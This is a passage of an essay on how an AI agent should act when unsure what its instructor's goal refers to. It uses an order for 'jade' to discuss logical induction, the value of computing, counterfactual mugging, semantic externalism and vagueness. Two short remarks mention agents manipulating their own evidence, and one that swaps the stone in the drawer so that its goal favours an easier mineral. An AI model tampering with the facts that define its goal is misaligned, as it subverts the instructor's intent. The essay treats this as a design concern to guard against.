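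The weights also mean that the market may correct its errors very slowly. A trader's weighted profit must stay below $3, so a trader with a budget of $1 that is tenth on the list can make at most about $6,000. The limit for the hundredth trader is over 10³⁰ dollars. If only the hundredth trader exploits a pattern, the prices may not reflect that pattern for an extremely long time.

### What a logical inductor guarantees

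The price of every sentence converges, because if a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability, with every theorem at $1 and every contradiction at $0.

The prices reflect some relationships between sentences much earlier. Suppose each day's program prints either "jadeite" or "nephrite", with no simple pattern. Once n is large enough, the prices on day n of program n's two possible outputs will add up to about $1, well before anyone can tell which word the program prints.

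When no efficient method could find a pattern in a sequence, the prices approach the frequencies of the outcomes. If distant digits of pi are unpredictable in this sense, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents and the price of "this digit is even" tends to 50 cents. The second result gives the jade agent a reason for its even credence that Hacking and Gaifman did not supply.

The prices are also calibrated in the long run. Among sentences priced near 80 cents, the proportion that are true tends to 80 per cent, if it converges. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which it doesn't converge. They group sentences into clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and make every sentence in a cluster depend on the same digit of pi. The right price for each sentence is 50 cents, but after a large cluster has turned out true, the reasoner looks badly calibrated. An agent could face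 the same problem if a billion orders all depended on one digit.

A logical inductor's current probabilities come to match the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. A value learner must meet a similar condition so that it has no reason to manipulate its own evidence. Under this condition, an agent can expect more thinking to make it better informed, but not to shift its probabilities towards jadeite in particular.

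### What it does not guarantee

All these guarantees concern the long run, and none specifies how long that is. *Logical Induction* shows that a logical inductor remains one even if every price is set to zero on day 23, because a trader can make only a limited profit from one bad day. The criterion therefore doesn't restrict what an agent believes on the day it has to fill an order.

The algorithm's prices are incoherent on every day, because it prices only finitely many sentences at a time and leaves the rest at zero, including some sentences together with their negations. Early on, conditional probabilities can also exceed 100 per cent. On day 17, the algorithm might price ψ at 1 cent and "φ and ψ" at 12 cents. The usual definition of conditional probability divides the second price by the first, which gives φ a probability of 1,200 per cent if ψ is true.

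No algorithm can have every property one might want. For example, one might want a reasoner that sees more and more examples of a true generalisation, such as "every number has property F", to approach certainty that it holds. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit. Research on the limits of computable inductive logics continues, and *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) addresses this subject.

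The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and it does not choose actions or decide which questions to think about. A shorter account of the theory, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), presents it as a partial solution. For an agent that has to hedge, the theory is useful mainly because it shows that probabilities for unproved statements can be better or worse, and that some have a principled basis.

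### What computing is worth

In the program version of the jade order, an agent that has a credence of one half and has to act now should split the plant, for a payoff of 6. This is the same result as for the stone in the drawer.

The difference is that the agent has to compute to do better. Testing stones won't help, and asking the instructor what they meant will help only if the instructor has run the program. A completed run raises the agent's expected payoff from 6 to 10, so the agent should be willing to give up as many as 4 units of production for it. If the run uses one unit, the agent should run the program and then make only the mineral the program outputs.

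The result can also be reused, because the program prints the same word wherever it runs. If ten orders of this size depend on the same program, one run is worth up to 40 units. But assaying one instructor's stone might reveal nothing about what another instructor has in a drawer.

A partial calculation may not change an agent's credence at all, whereas even a weak scratch test can shift it. For example, an agent that has done half the work needed to find a distant digit of pi will probably still have a credence of one half that the digit is even.

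Other calculations give their results in stages, so an agent must decide when to stop. Suppose the program checks three distant digits and prints "jadeite" if at least two are even, and that computing each digit reduces the agent's payoff by one unit. If the first digit is even, the probability of "jadeite" rises to 0.75, and making only jadeite has an expected payoff of 7.5. Computing a second digit would either make "jadeite" certain or return its probability to 0.5, for an expected payoff of 8 before the one-unit deduction. The gain of 0.5 is smaller than the deduction, so an agent that considers one step at a time will stop.

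That would be a mistake. If the agent is willing to compute the third digit whenever the first two disagree, it will always find the answer, and the extra computing will subtract 1.5 units on average, so it can expect 8.5 instead of 7.5. Logical induction doesn't help with this sort of planning, since, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, their algorithm doesn't "think about what to think about".

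The agent also needs to estimate whether the program will ever finish. If a program runs forever but the axioms cannot prove it, a logical inductor never becomes certain that it runs forever. But the inductor learns to give a very low probability to the program finishing within any particular computable time limit. An agent could then reasonably stop waiting, though an order that depended on such a program would not specify any mineral.

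*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) treats this sort of ignorance, which it calls "computational uncertainty", as a separate source of error. It considers statements about what probability an ideal calculation would give, such as "the probability of rain on this evidence is between 0.6 and 0.8". Such a statement is already true or false, but a predictor with limited resources will give it a probability between 0 and 1. If the predictor's own estimate is 0.7, and is known to be within 0.05 of the ideal figure, then the statement is true. More computing makes this margin smaller. The paper separately assumes that the predictor interprets statements adequately. More computing would not help an agent that had misunderstood which program the instructor meant.

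### Averaging over impossible cases

The calculation that favours splitting the plant looks the same as before, but it can no longer be an average over possible worlds. Every column of the jade table described some possible worlds in the sample version, but one column describes none in the program version. If the program prints "jadeite", a meta-utility function that sets the goal by the program's output selects U_J, the utility function that counts units of jadeite, in every possible world. An average over those worlds gives no weight to U_N, which counts nephrite. The agent would maximise that average by making only jadeite, but it can't work this out until it knows which word the program prints.

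To hedge, the agent has to average over cases that it has not ruled out, even though one of them is impossible. The loose worlds of logical induction make this possible, since they include contradictory cases until the deductive process eliminates them. Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value of a quantity X between 0 and 1 using the prices of sentences about it:

E(X) = (1/k) × [P("X > 0") + P("X > 1/k") + … + P("X > (k − 1)/k")]

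Here k sets the precision. Let X be one tenth of the payoff from making only jadeite, so X is 1 if the program prints "jadeite" and 0 if it prints "nephrite". At even credence, each of the k sentences has a probability of one half, so E(X) is 0.5 and the expected payoff is 5. If X is instead one tenth of the split plant's payoff, it is certainly 0.6. With k = 10, six of the ten sentences are then true, so E(X) is 0.6 and the expected payoff is 6.

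This is enough for the jade table, but some decisions require more than a probability for each impossible case. The agent may also have to work out what would follow if the case were true. People can sometimes do this. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of mathematicians who say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Standard logic doesn't help, because everything follows from a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues consider it unclear whether logical inductors give sensible answers to these questions.

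### Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin

In the thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, what an agent should do depends on how it treats cases that did not happen. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed tails.

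Paying now loses $100. But if the agent had chosen a policy before the toss, it would have chosen to pay, because that policy had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing had an expected value of zero.

*The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* describes a version of the problem with smaller sums as two worlds. In one, the agent decides whether to give the predictor $10. In the other, the predictor decides whether to give the agent $100, based on what the agent does in the first world. If the agent cares equally about both worlds, paying leaves it $90 better off in total.

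The same problem can use a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. The predictor asks for $100 if the digit is even and pays the reward if it is odd. The agent computes the digit and finds that it is even. There is no possible world in which the digit is odd, so the agent cannot justify paying by pointing to one where it would have received the reward.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a LessWrong post, still gives an argument for paying. Suppose an AI that cannot compute the digit has to write a successor program that can, and the successor will face this problem. Deciding whether the successor should pay if asked amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi should accept, so it will write a program that pays even after learning that the digit is even. If the AI would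 itself refuse in the same position, it is not the sort of agent it would choose to build. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* also holds that an agent that cannot compute the digit should agree to pay.

A commenter in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objects that the problem is not well defined if the agent checks the digit. Suppose the digit is odd. The predictor then has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even and the agent had verified this. But an agent that checked correctly would have found an odd digit. The predictor could lie to an agent that didn't check, or imagine that the agent's check had malfunctioned, but then the agent would have to consider whether it was being deceived or had made a mistake.

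The answer also depends on how the predictor makes its prediction. An agent might compute the digit and pay only if it is odd. If the predictor runs this agent's program unchanged and asks it for money, the simulated agent pays when the digit is odd, and the real one receives $10,000. When the digit is even, the agent refuses and loses nothing. But if the predictor first edits the program so that its calculation returns "even", the simulated agent refuses and the real agent gets no reward. Such an edit is fairly easy to picture for a single subroutine that computes a digit of pi, but it is much harder to say what an agent would do if zero were odd.

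An agent that chooses policies in advance also has to decide how far in advance. The bet looks attractive before the agent computes the digit but looks like a loss afterwards. An agent that ignored all its calculations would have to treat even simple arithmetic as undecided, but ordinary expected utility theory gives it no reason to pick one earlier stage of its calculations over another.

When the goal itself depends on the digit, agreeing to the predictor's request is even harder to justify. Suppose the jade program has printed "nephrite", and a predictor asks the agent to give up one unit of nephrite. If the program had printed "jadeite", the predictor would have supplied five extra units of jadeite, provided it expected the agent to give up the nephrite in the present case. Before running the program, the agent would have valued a policy of agreeing at 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2 units. Now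 it would be giving up a unit of the right mineral for the sake of U_J, which is not the correct utility function in any possible world. In the sample version, an agent that agreed could point to possible worlds where the stone in the drawer was jadeite and the extra jadeite would have filled the order.

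## Reference fixed by facts outside the agent

In the sample version of the jade order, "jade" refers to whatever mineral is in the instructor's drawer, although neither the instructor nor the agent has tested it. According to semantic externalism, what many ordinary words refer to likewise depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. If this view is right, people often don't know what their own words refer to, and much of this is ignorance about the world. But the sample version also stipulates the rule that connects "jade" to a mineral. Without that stipulation, an agent could know everything about the minerals and still not know which rule applies.

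### Twin Earth

The best-known argument for externalism is a thought experiment by Putnam. Twin Earth is a planet almost exactly like Earth, where people also speak English. The clear liquid that fills its lakes and falls as rain has a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ, instead of H₂O. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell it from water. In 1750, before chemists on either planet could have found the difference, a man on Earth called Oscar has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth. The two have the same thoughts and feelings, including the same beliefs about "water". Yet Oscar's word refers to H₂O, and his duplicate's word refers to XYZ.

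Putnam argues that meanings "just ain't in the head" by challenging two assumptions that philosophers had usually made together. The first is that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state, and the second is that a word's meaning determines what it applies to. Together they imply that two people in the same psychological state must use a word for the same things, but the two Oscars do not.

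Putnam uses the way people teach the word "water" to answer the objection that it covered both liquids in 1750 and that chemists narrowed it later. Someone who points at a glass and says "this liquid is called water" is telling the learner that anything is water if it is the same liquid as what is in the glass. The teacher assumes that the glass holds the same liquid as most of what people call water, and will take the lesson back if it turns out to hold gin. Whether two samples are the same liquid is a theoretical question that may take any amount of research to settle, so people can get it wrong for centuries without meaning anything different by the word.

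Two samples are the same liquid if they agree in their important properties, and Putnam allows that importance depends on people's interests. Composition is usually the important property, but the local samples may turn out to have more than one hidden structure. If H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, he says, there would have been two kinds of water, as there are two kinds of jade. Longy, in *Do we need two notions of natural kind...*, notes that "jade" showed all the features of a natural-kind term until the 1860s. People can evidently use a word just as they use "water" and still wrongly assume that their samples share a hidden structure.

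### Whom to ask

In 1750 nobody knew the chemical difference between water and XYZ, but more often someone other than the speaker knows what a word refers to. Putnam says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two are exactly the same. His word "elm" still refers to elms, because other people can tell the trees apart and he uses the word as they do. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. Gold is another example, since many people wear gold rings but only a few need to know how to test for gold.

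This affects whom an agent should ask about its goal. Suppose an instructor who cannot tell elm from beech orders an elm cabinet. The instructor knows best what the cabinet is for, but a forester is a better judge of which planks are elm. The instructor can still settle whether they meant to use the word as other people do. Someone who says "elm" while pointing at a beech may want elm, or may want wood from that tree.

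### Names and necessity

Saul Kripke reached similar conclusions independently, starting from proper names. He argued against the theory that a name is short for a description, such as "the pupil of Plato who taught Alexander" for "Aristotle". *'Good' On Twin Earth* (Sayre-McCord, 1997) summarises the objections. Aristotle would still have been Aristotle if he had died young or gone into politics. Historians could discover that he did few of the things people credit him with. Another man would not be Aristotle just because he fitted the description.

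In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke separates a theory of what a name means from a theory of how it gets its reference. A description might fix a name's reference without giving its meaning. Someone could use the description to pick out a person, then use the name for that person even when talking about situations where the description would not fit. A name that works this way is a rigid designator. "Nixon" is rigid, but "the man who won the election in 1968" is not, because if Nixon had lost, the description would have picked out somebody else.

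Kripke and Putnam both extend this to natural kinds. If "water" rigidly names H₂O, then water is H₂O in every possible world, even though people needed experiments to find this out. Kripke separates the question of whether something could have been otherwise, which is about the world, from the question of whether people can know it without observation, which is about knowledge. His example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It is necessarily true if it is true at all, but nobody knew whether it was true when he gave his lectures.

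Putnam later distanced himself from Kripke's idea that a substance has an essence, which it keeps in every possible world. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that without this idea, externalism cannot support Putnam's conclusion about Twin Earth. Anyone who gives up essences then has to explain why H₂O and XYZ are two substances instead of two varieties of water.

Rigidity also seems to be a problem for the empirical account, which uses a meta-utility function to turn doubt about a goal into doubt about the world. Suppose the stone in the drawer is jadeite and "jade" is rigid. Then jade is jadeite even in worlds where the drawer holds nephrite, so the instructor's order is for jadeite in every possible world. The agent's doubt about its goal would no longer seem to be doubt about which world is actual.

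### Two ways of considering a world

Two-dimensional semantics deals with this by giving each possible world two roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* illustrates this with a table for "water" whose two worlds are Earth and Twin Earth. A similar table can be made for the jade order, under the rule that "jade" refers to the mineral that was in the drawer when the instructor spoke.

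| | What "jade" picks out in a world where the drawer holds jadeite | What "jade" picks out in a world where the drawer holds nephrite |
|---|---|---|
| If the drawer actually holds jadeite | jadeite | jadeite |
| If the drawer actually holds nephrite | nephrite | nephrite |

Each row treats one world as the actual one and shows what "jade" would then pick out in both. The two entries in a row are the same because "jade" is rigid, and the rows differ because the actual contents of the drawer determine which mineral the word names.

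The agent has not tested the stone, so it does not know which row is right. The entries that matter to it are on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which shows what "jade" refers to in each world if that world is actual. Asking "What if the stone turns out to be nephrite?" means moving to the second row, where the agent should make nephrite. Asking "What if it had been nephrite?" about a stone that is really jadeite means staying in the first row, where the agent should still make jadeite.

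The empirical account holds again if the meta-utility function follows the diagonal. The agent gives each row a probability and hedges as before. At even odds, it assays the stone if it can and splits the plant if it cannot. Whatever the metaphysics of jade, an agent that knows the reference-fixing rule but not which world is actual has ordinary empirical uncertainty about its goal.

As in the pill test, the rule has to specify a time. Otherwise, an agent that found nephrite easier to make could swap the stone before delivery. On Putnam's account, a substance at another time or place, or in another possible world, has to match the water around here to count as water. An order that works the same way gives the agent no reason to swap the stone in the drawer.

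### Where the rule comes from

The rule is an assumption of the table, but the philosophers who developed two-dimensional semantics disagree about where the rule comes from. They would therefore also disagree about what an agent that doubted the rule was missing.

Frank Jackson calls the diagonal the A-intension (for "actual") and the row for the real world the C-intension (for "counterfactual"). He thinks competent speakers implicitly share the rule. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a diner who asks for the salt gets salt rather than sugar because both people at the table would classify roughly the same things as salt. Jackson explains this agreement by a convention that everyone associates the same rule with the word. Speakers can work out the rule by judging hypothetical cases, much as linguists work out a grammar from people's judgments about sentences.

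Internalists, who think that the rule for what a word refers to is in the head, have a reply to Putnam. Readers who have never met agree about what "water" refers to on Twin Earth. Jackson takes their agreement as evidence that they were all applying the same rule, which Putnam's story merely reveals. Internalists can therefore concede that the referent is outside the head while holding that what speakers understand is inside it.

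David Chalmers relies on ideal reasoning instead of convention. He takes a complete description of how the actual world might be and asks whether an ideal reasoner could coherently accept it while denying a given sentence. If not, the sentence is true on the diagonal for that description. Two people may have different rules for the same word, and neither needs to know their own rule, even implicitly.

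In *Assertion Revisited*, Robert Stalnaker treats what a word means as a contingent fact about the world. In his example, a policeman tells a driver to wear glasses. The driver says "I've got contacts", and the policeman replies that he doesn't care who the driver knows. Some facts determine what the driver's remark means, and others determine whether it is true, given that meaning. The policeman's beliefs fit only worlds where the driver's words mean something other than what they actually mean. Stalnaker uses two-dimensional tables to represent this kind of ignorance, not to describe a rule that speakers have in their heads.

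An agent unsure what its rule means would therefore need different things to resolve its uncertainty on each view. On Jackson's view, it would need to know how speakers are disposed to classify things. On Chalmers's, it might only need to finish reasoning, in which case its uncertainty would be logical. On Stalnaker's, it would need to know how people's words are connected with their surroundings, which is an empirical matter.

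Critics of Jackson and Chalmers complain that nobody has produced a plausible analysis of a name or a natural-kind term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Two-Dimensional Semantics*, these critics expect any precise definition to face counterexamples. The objection is weaker against Chalmers's version, since a person might judge every fully described case correctly without being able to state a definition. Chalmers also argues that any evidence that would help with the verdict can be included in the description, so that reason alone can then reach it. But his claim is about ideal reasoners, so it gives little help to someone with an incomplete description, limited time and an order to fill.

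### When the rule is in doubt

Two-dimensionalists do not agree on the rule that fixes what a word refers to, even for "water". Jackson's method might yield the rule that water is the actual chemical kind that is clear and drinkable and fills the lakes around here. Another candidate is that water is the actual natural kind that has been the dominant cause of the community's past use of the word. Both rules pick out the same substance, but similar rules for "jade" in 1850 could pick out different things.

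Suppose a European orders jade in that year. Under one rule, the word refers to the mineral of the stones that first received the name, the Mesoamerican amulets. Under another, it refers to the mineral that has caused most of the word's recent use, the one in Chinese carvings. The buyer assumes that the amulets and the carvings are the same mineral. The table shows what each rule picks out, depending on whether the buyer is right.

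| State of the world | First-naming rule | Dominant-source rule |
|---|---|---|
| Amulets are jadeite, carvings are nephrite | jadeite | nephrite |
| Amulets and carvings are both nephrite | nephrite | nephrite |

If the second row were right, it would not matter which rule was correct. Chemists later found that the first row is right. Their discovery removed a doubt about the world, but it also meant that uncertainty about the rule could now ruin an order.

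The original jade payoffs show how the two kinds of doubt interact. Suppose the agent gives each row and each rule a probability of one half, independently. Nephrite is then right in three of four equally likely cases, so making only nephrite has an expected payoff of 7.5, compared with 6 for splitting the plant. If a free analysis could reveal the row, the expected payoff would rise to 8, because the agent would make nephrite for 10 half the time and split the plant for 6 the other half. Learning only the rule would also raise it to 8, and learning both would raise it to 10.

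The agent knows how to find out which row is right, because it can analyse the stones. The 8 and the 10 for learning the rule apply only if there is some comparable way to find out about rules.

### Putting probabilities on rules

An agent can write down a prior over rules. Its credence that jade is jadeite is then the total probability of the combinations of a world and a rule that yield jadeite. This looks natural on Stalnaker's view, because if possible worlds already differ in what words mean, a prior over worlds includes a prior over rules, and doubt about the rule is part of the doubt about the world.

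It is hard to say what would count as evidence for one rule over another. Suppose that under one principle, the correct rule is whichever best fits how speakers would classify hypothetical cases, and under a rival principle, it is whichever makes most of their past statements true. A record of what Europeans said about jade might favour the first-naming rule under one principle and the dominant-source rule under the other. To learn from the record, the agent also needs a prior over principles and some reason for choosing that prior, so the same difficulty arises for principles as for rules.

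The agent can still act. Suppose it gives the classification principle a probability of 0.6 and the true-statements principle 0.4. On its evidence, jadeite is 90 per cent likely under the first principle and 20 per cent likely under the second. Its credence in jadeite is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, so making only jadeite has an expected value of 6.2, slightly more than splitting. Any finite number of levels can be reduced to a single credence in this way.

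But an agent that had started with 0.5 for each principle would have reached 0.55 and split the plant. If nothing either agent could observe bears on the choice of principle, neither will ever have a reason to move towards the other. The starting number then works more like a preference than an estimate, as the odds did with the sealed coin.

Externalists have a good but limited reply to the regress. Speakers in 1750 referred to water without a theory of reference. If facts about use and surroundings determine which rule is correct, they do so whether or not anybody can justify a prior at every level. The regress may prevent the agent from finding out which rule is correct, but it does not show that none is. As long as there is a correct rule, a prior over rules can make sense even if the agent will never learn which one it is.

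### Putnam's model-theoretic argument

Within a few years of publishing the Twin Earth story, Putnam began to argue against that last assumption. His model-theoretic argument concludes that nothing about how people use a language determines a single way of connecting its words to things. A simple version in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) works by systematically swapping the words' referents.

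Suppose a piece of jade is in the drawer and a piece of chalk is on the desk, so the sentence "The jade is in the drawer" is true. Now reinterpret "the jade" as a name for the chalk, and reinterpret "is in the drawer" so that it applies to the chalk and not to the jade. The sentence is still true. In general, let π be any rule that exchanges objects one for one. Give each name that referred to an object x the new referent π(x), and let each predicate apply to π(x) exactly when it used to apply to x. Then

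"n is F" is true under the new interpretation if and only if it was true under the old one

because the exchange in the name cancels the exchange in the predicate. The same goes for more complicated sentences built with "not", "and" and "every". A different exchange can be used for each possible world, so it does not help to require that sentences have the right truth value in every world. Even an infinite list of which sentences are true in which situations would fit "jade" referring to chalk.

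The natural objection is that jade, not chalk, causes people to say "jade". Putnam replied that this is just more theory. The objection adds the sentence "Jade causes people to say 'jade'" to the list, and someone can make that sentence true too by reinterpreting "causes".

The philosopher David Lewis answered Hilary Putnam in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). According to a causal theory of reference, the correct interpretation must match the actual causes, whatever anybody says about them. Making a certain sentence about causes true is not the requirement. This seems right, because otherwise someone could refute any explanation by reinterpreting its sentences.

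Lewis agreed with Putnam that fitting the accepted sentences is not enough, but he proposed a different additional constraint. Some properties mark real similarities between things, such as having the crystal structure of jadeite. Others group things arbitrarily, such as being either a piece of chalk on a desk or a jadeite stone that nobody has put in a drawer. Lewis held that properties of the first sort are more eligible to be meant. On his view, the correct interpretation best balances fitting what speakers say with assigning eligible properties to their words. The chalk interpretation fits the sentences perfectly but assigns a less eligible property.

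Anyone who accepts that the world has such divisions has a reason to dismiss the swapped interpretations. The jade order is harder, because jadeite and nephrite are both genuine kinds of mineral. Suppose that 70 per cent of the stones people have called jade are nephrite and the rest are jadeite. Reading "jade" as "nephrite" fits 70 per cent of past use, while reading it as "nephrite or jadeite" fits all of it but combines two kinds. With a 20-point penalty for combining them, the combined reading scores 80 against 70 for nephrite, but with a 40-point penalty it scores only 60.

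Lewis did not say how to weigh fit against eligibility, and it is hard to see what would determine the weights. Without fixed weights, his reply rules out absurd referents for "jade" but may still leave several sensible ones. Some philosophers would insist that one of these is correct, even if nobody could discover which.

### Moral Twin Earth

Lewis's appeal to real similarities works best for words where people let science decide which similarities matter. Sayre-McCord points out that two samples of liquid always belong to many of the same kinds, such as "drinkable" or "collected in a bucket". "Water" refers to H₂O partly because speakers defer to chemistry about which kind is relevant. It is doubtful whether they would defer in the same way about "good".

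Some moral philosophers have proposed that "good" refers to whatever natural property causally regulates people's use of the word, as H₂O regulates their use of "water". This view offers a reply to Moore's open-question argument, since people could discover that goodness is, say, pleasure, just as they discovered that water is H₂O.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons tested the proposal with another imaginary planet, Moral Twin Earth, in an argument that Sayre-McCord describes and then answers. People there use "good" and "right" much as people on Earth do, to recommend actions and to praise and blame. Suppose that pleasure regulates the use of "good" on Earth, while what people desire to desire regulates it on Moral Twin Earth. If "good" worked like "water", the word would refer to different properties on the two planets. An Earthling who called an act good and a twin who denied it would both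 be right and merely talking past each other.

Most people think instead that the Earthling and the twin disagree about what is good. Horgan and Timmons conclude that a moral word gets its meaning from its role in guiding action, not from the property behind its use. They favour noncognitivism, the view that moral statements do not describe things as having moral properties. The same intuition counts against Yudkowsky's account of "right", on which two people whose minds compute different functions are not disagreeing about the same question.

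Horgan and Timmons also put the argument as an open question. Competent speakers who learn that H₂O regulates their use of "water" will consider it settled that H₂O is water. If they learned that pleasure regulates their use of "good", they could still sensibly ask whether pleasure is good. Sayre-McCord objects that this misstates the causal theory. The theory is a hypothesis about how words get their referents, and people can speak English well without accepting it.

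His main reply is that "good", like "water", refers to the kind that its instances have in common, but that the best moral theory, rather than science, determines what that kind is. Followers of John Rawls, utilitarians and egalitarians apply "just" by different tests, but they can all be talking about justice if each test is an attempt to identify instances of the same moral kind. Speakers on Earth and Moral Twin Earth could likewise be talking about the same moral kind, even if scientists in every field would put their examples in different categories.

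Sayre-McCord supports this with a case that prompts the opposite intuition. Suppose a community applies "just" strictly to whatever conforms to its own rules, and neither the rules nor anything that conforms to them is even roughly just. The word still guides what people there do. He thinks we would say they are talking about social approval, not justice, although we would certainly be in conflict with them over how to behave. If so, two words can play the same role in guiding action without having the same meaning.

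The case is persuasive but not decisive. Sayre-McCord relies on what he expects readers to say, and someone with Horgan and Timmons's intuitions could insist that the community has appalling views about justice. Sayre-McCord also predicts that committed hedonists would say the twins mean something else by "good", because the twins' use of the word responds to something other than pleasure. That makes judgments about meaning depend on moral judgments, so the thought experiment cannot be a neutral test of either.

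If an agent is ordered to do what is good, what it should investigate depends on which of these theories is right. If "good" works like "water", the agent should investigate what has caused people to use the word. On Earth it would become confident that "good" refers to pleasure. An equally careful agent on Moral Twin Earth would conclude that it refers to desired desires, and neither agent would be mistaken. If Horgan and Timmons are right, there is no property for such an investigation to find. If Sayre-McCord is right, there may be such a property, but the agent would have to do moral philosophy to find out what its orders meant.

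## Choosing when nothing settles what the goal refers to

In the open version of the jade order, the agent still has to run the plant, even though it has nothing left to learn or calculate and the recorded uses of the word are evenly split between jadeite and nephrite.

Philosophers have mostly discussed such cases under the heading of vagueness. Even a complete description of a man's scalp can seem to leave open whether he is bald. Some philosophers think there is a fact here that we don't know, in which case the agent can hedge exactly as it did when the stone was in the drawer. Others think there is no such fact, and if they are right, it is much less clear what hedging could achieve.

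### A boundary that nobody can find

According to epistemicism, vague words have sharp boundaries that people cannot locate, so one particular pebble turns a pile into a heap, and every man is either bald or not. Timothy Williamson, the view's best-known defender, explains why the boundaries are unknowable, and Robert Williams (2017) sets out his explanation in *Indeterminate Oughts*. Where a word's boundary lies depends on how the whole community uses the word, and tiny changes in usage would move it. Suppose someone looks along a row of colour patches that gradually stop being blue and guesses that patch 545 is the last blue one. Even if the guess is right, it is not knowledge, because it could easily have been wrong. Slightly different usage among distant strangers would have put the boundary elsewhere.

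Jade fits this explanation well. Since the record is exactly balanced, one more carving sold as jade might have changed which mineral the word refers to. An epistemicist would say that the word in the order refers to one of the two minerals and that the agent can't know which. As with the sealed coin, the agent should then split the plant and not pay for any inquiry, because nothing it could learn would change its credence of one half.

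Williams likes the economy of this approach but finds it peculiar. People who are unsure about something can wonder about it, look for evidence and hope for a particular answer. None of this seems to make sense for someone who knows that there is no fact of the matter. The epistemicist has to reply that nobody knows that there is no fact of the matter.

His main objection concerns moral words. In one of his examples, a voter said something at a party about supporting Mary in an election, but has since learned that Fred's policies are much better. The voter remembers the exact words, but they were ambiguous, and the voter was borderline too drunk to make a promise. If breaking a promise is wrong, it is indeterminate whether voting for Fred is permissible. Epistemicism can explain the voter's ignorance only if "permissible" refers to something slightly different whenever people use it slightly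 differently. But the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment suggests that moral words keep their referents even when two communities apply them very differently.

A word's meaning might stay the same through large changes in usage and still shift with small ones. Williams replies that the intuition is just as strong when the two communities differ only about borderline cases. That may be so, but the intuition was already contestable. The objection also doesn't apply to "jade", whose meaning has moved from one mineral to another with use. And it is an objection to only one explanation of the ignorance, so indeterminacy could still produce ordinary uncertainty even if the objection is right. Williams thinks this idea would do better on a theory that treats indeterminacy as a basic feature of the world. On such a theory, people can be uncertain in the ordinary way whether flooding will stop tomorrow's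 trains, even if nothing yet settles whether it will.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about value

Even if the agent's doubt is ordinary uncertainty, it may not be the kind to average over. Williams considers a moral rule that gives an outcome a value of 1 if it has some feature and 0 otherwise. One act leads to an outcome that is a borderline case of having the feature. Another act has an expected value of 0.8.

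If the doubt about the feature is about facts, an agent with even credence should value the first act at 0.5 and choose the second. But Williams believes that doubt about what is valuable should play no part in deciding what an agent ought to do. Only the correct values count, even if the agent doesn't know them. If the doubt about the feature is about what is valuable, the first act is worth either 1 or 0, and the agent can't tell which, so it can't tell whether the second act is better.

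In the jade order, too, the best choice depends on how the agent treats its doubt. If it treats the doubt as one about facts, making either mineral alone has an expected value of 5, and splitting the plant between them has an expected value of 6. If it treats the doubt as one about value, making only jadeite is worth either 10 or 0, and making only nephrite is worth the other amount. The agent can then be sure that one of these acts is better than splitting, so it no longer has a reason to split.

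It is hard to say which description is right. The agent has a full account of both minerals and still doesn't know what a warehouse of jadeite is worth, so it seems to be ignorant about value. Yet it knows the rule that each unit of jade counts as one, and doubts only how the rule applies. Williams leans towards treating the doubt as factual but knows of no compelling argument either way. The question matters less to anyone who rejects his view that doubt about value is irrelevant. An agent with a meta-utility function averages over its candidate goals under either description, so it values the disputed act at 0.5.

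### Gaps, gluts and degrees of truth

Some philosophers hold that a borderline claim is neither true nor false, or both, or true to some degree. Williams uses an invented example to show that these theories can sometimes remove the agent's difficulty. A bower bird wants it to be true of as many things as possible that they are blue. Pecking to the right creates one blue object, and pecking to the left creates two borderline ones.

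If borderline claims are neither true nor false, pecking left adds nothing, so the bird should peck right. If they are both true and false, pecking left adds two. If truth comes in degrees, pecking left adds 1.2 when each object is blue to degree 0.6, but only 0.8 when each is blue to degree 0.4.

Suppose the jade order likewise asks for as many units as possible for which "this is jade" is true, and that both minerals are borderline cases of jade.

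| Theory of borderline claims | Make one mineral only | Split the plant, six units of each |
|---|---|---|
| Neither true nor false | 0 | 0 |
| Both true and false | 10 | 12 |
| True to degree 0.5 | 5 | 6 |

Under the degree theory, the agent gets the same numbers as it would under epistemicism, but it isn't ignorant of anything. Under the theory with truth gaps, it has no reason to run the plant.

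These results depend on how the goal is worded. In ordinary logic, "units of jade" and "units of which it is true that they are jade" are equivalent. Under a theory with gaps they can differ, and with the first wording the value of the output is still indeterminate. Williams does not claim that anyone has to adopt the second wording, and an instructor who just says "make jade" has probably never considered the difference.

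### Sharpenings and the Cabinet

Williams's own theory, in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), keeps ordinary logic and changes the rule for making decisions. It starts from sharpenings, the admissible ways of making an indeterminate concept precise. Each sharpening must get the clear cases right and decide every borderline case. A claim is determinately true if it is true on every sharpening, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others. "Jade is jadeite" is indeterminate because it is true on one sharpening of the order and false on the other. "Jade is either jadeite or nephrite" is true on both, so it is determinately true.

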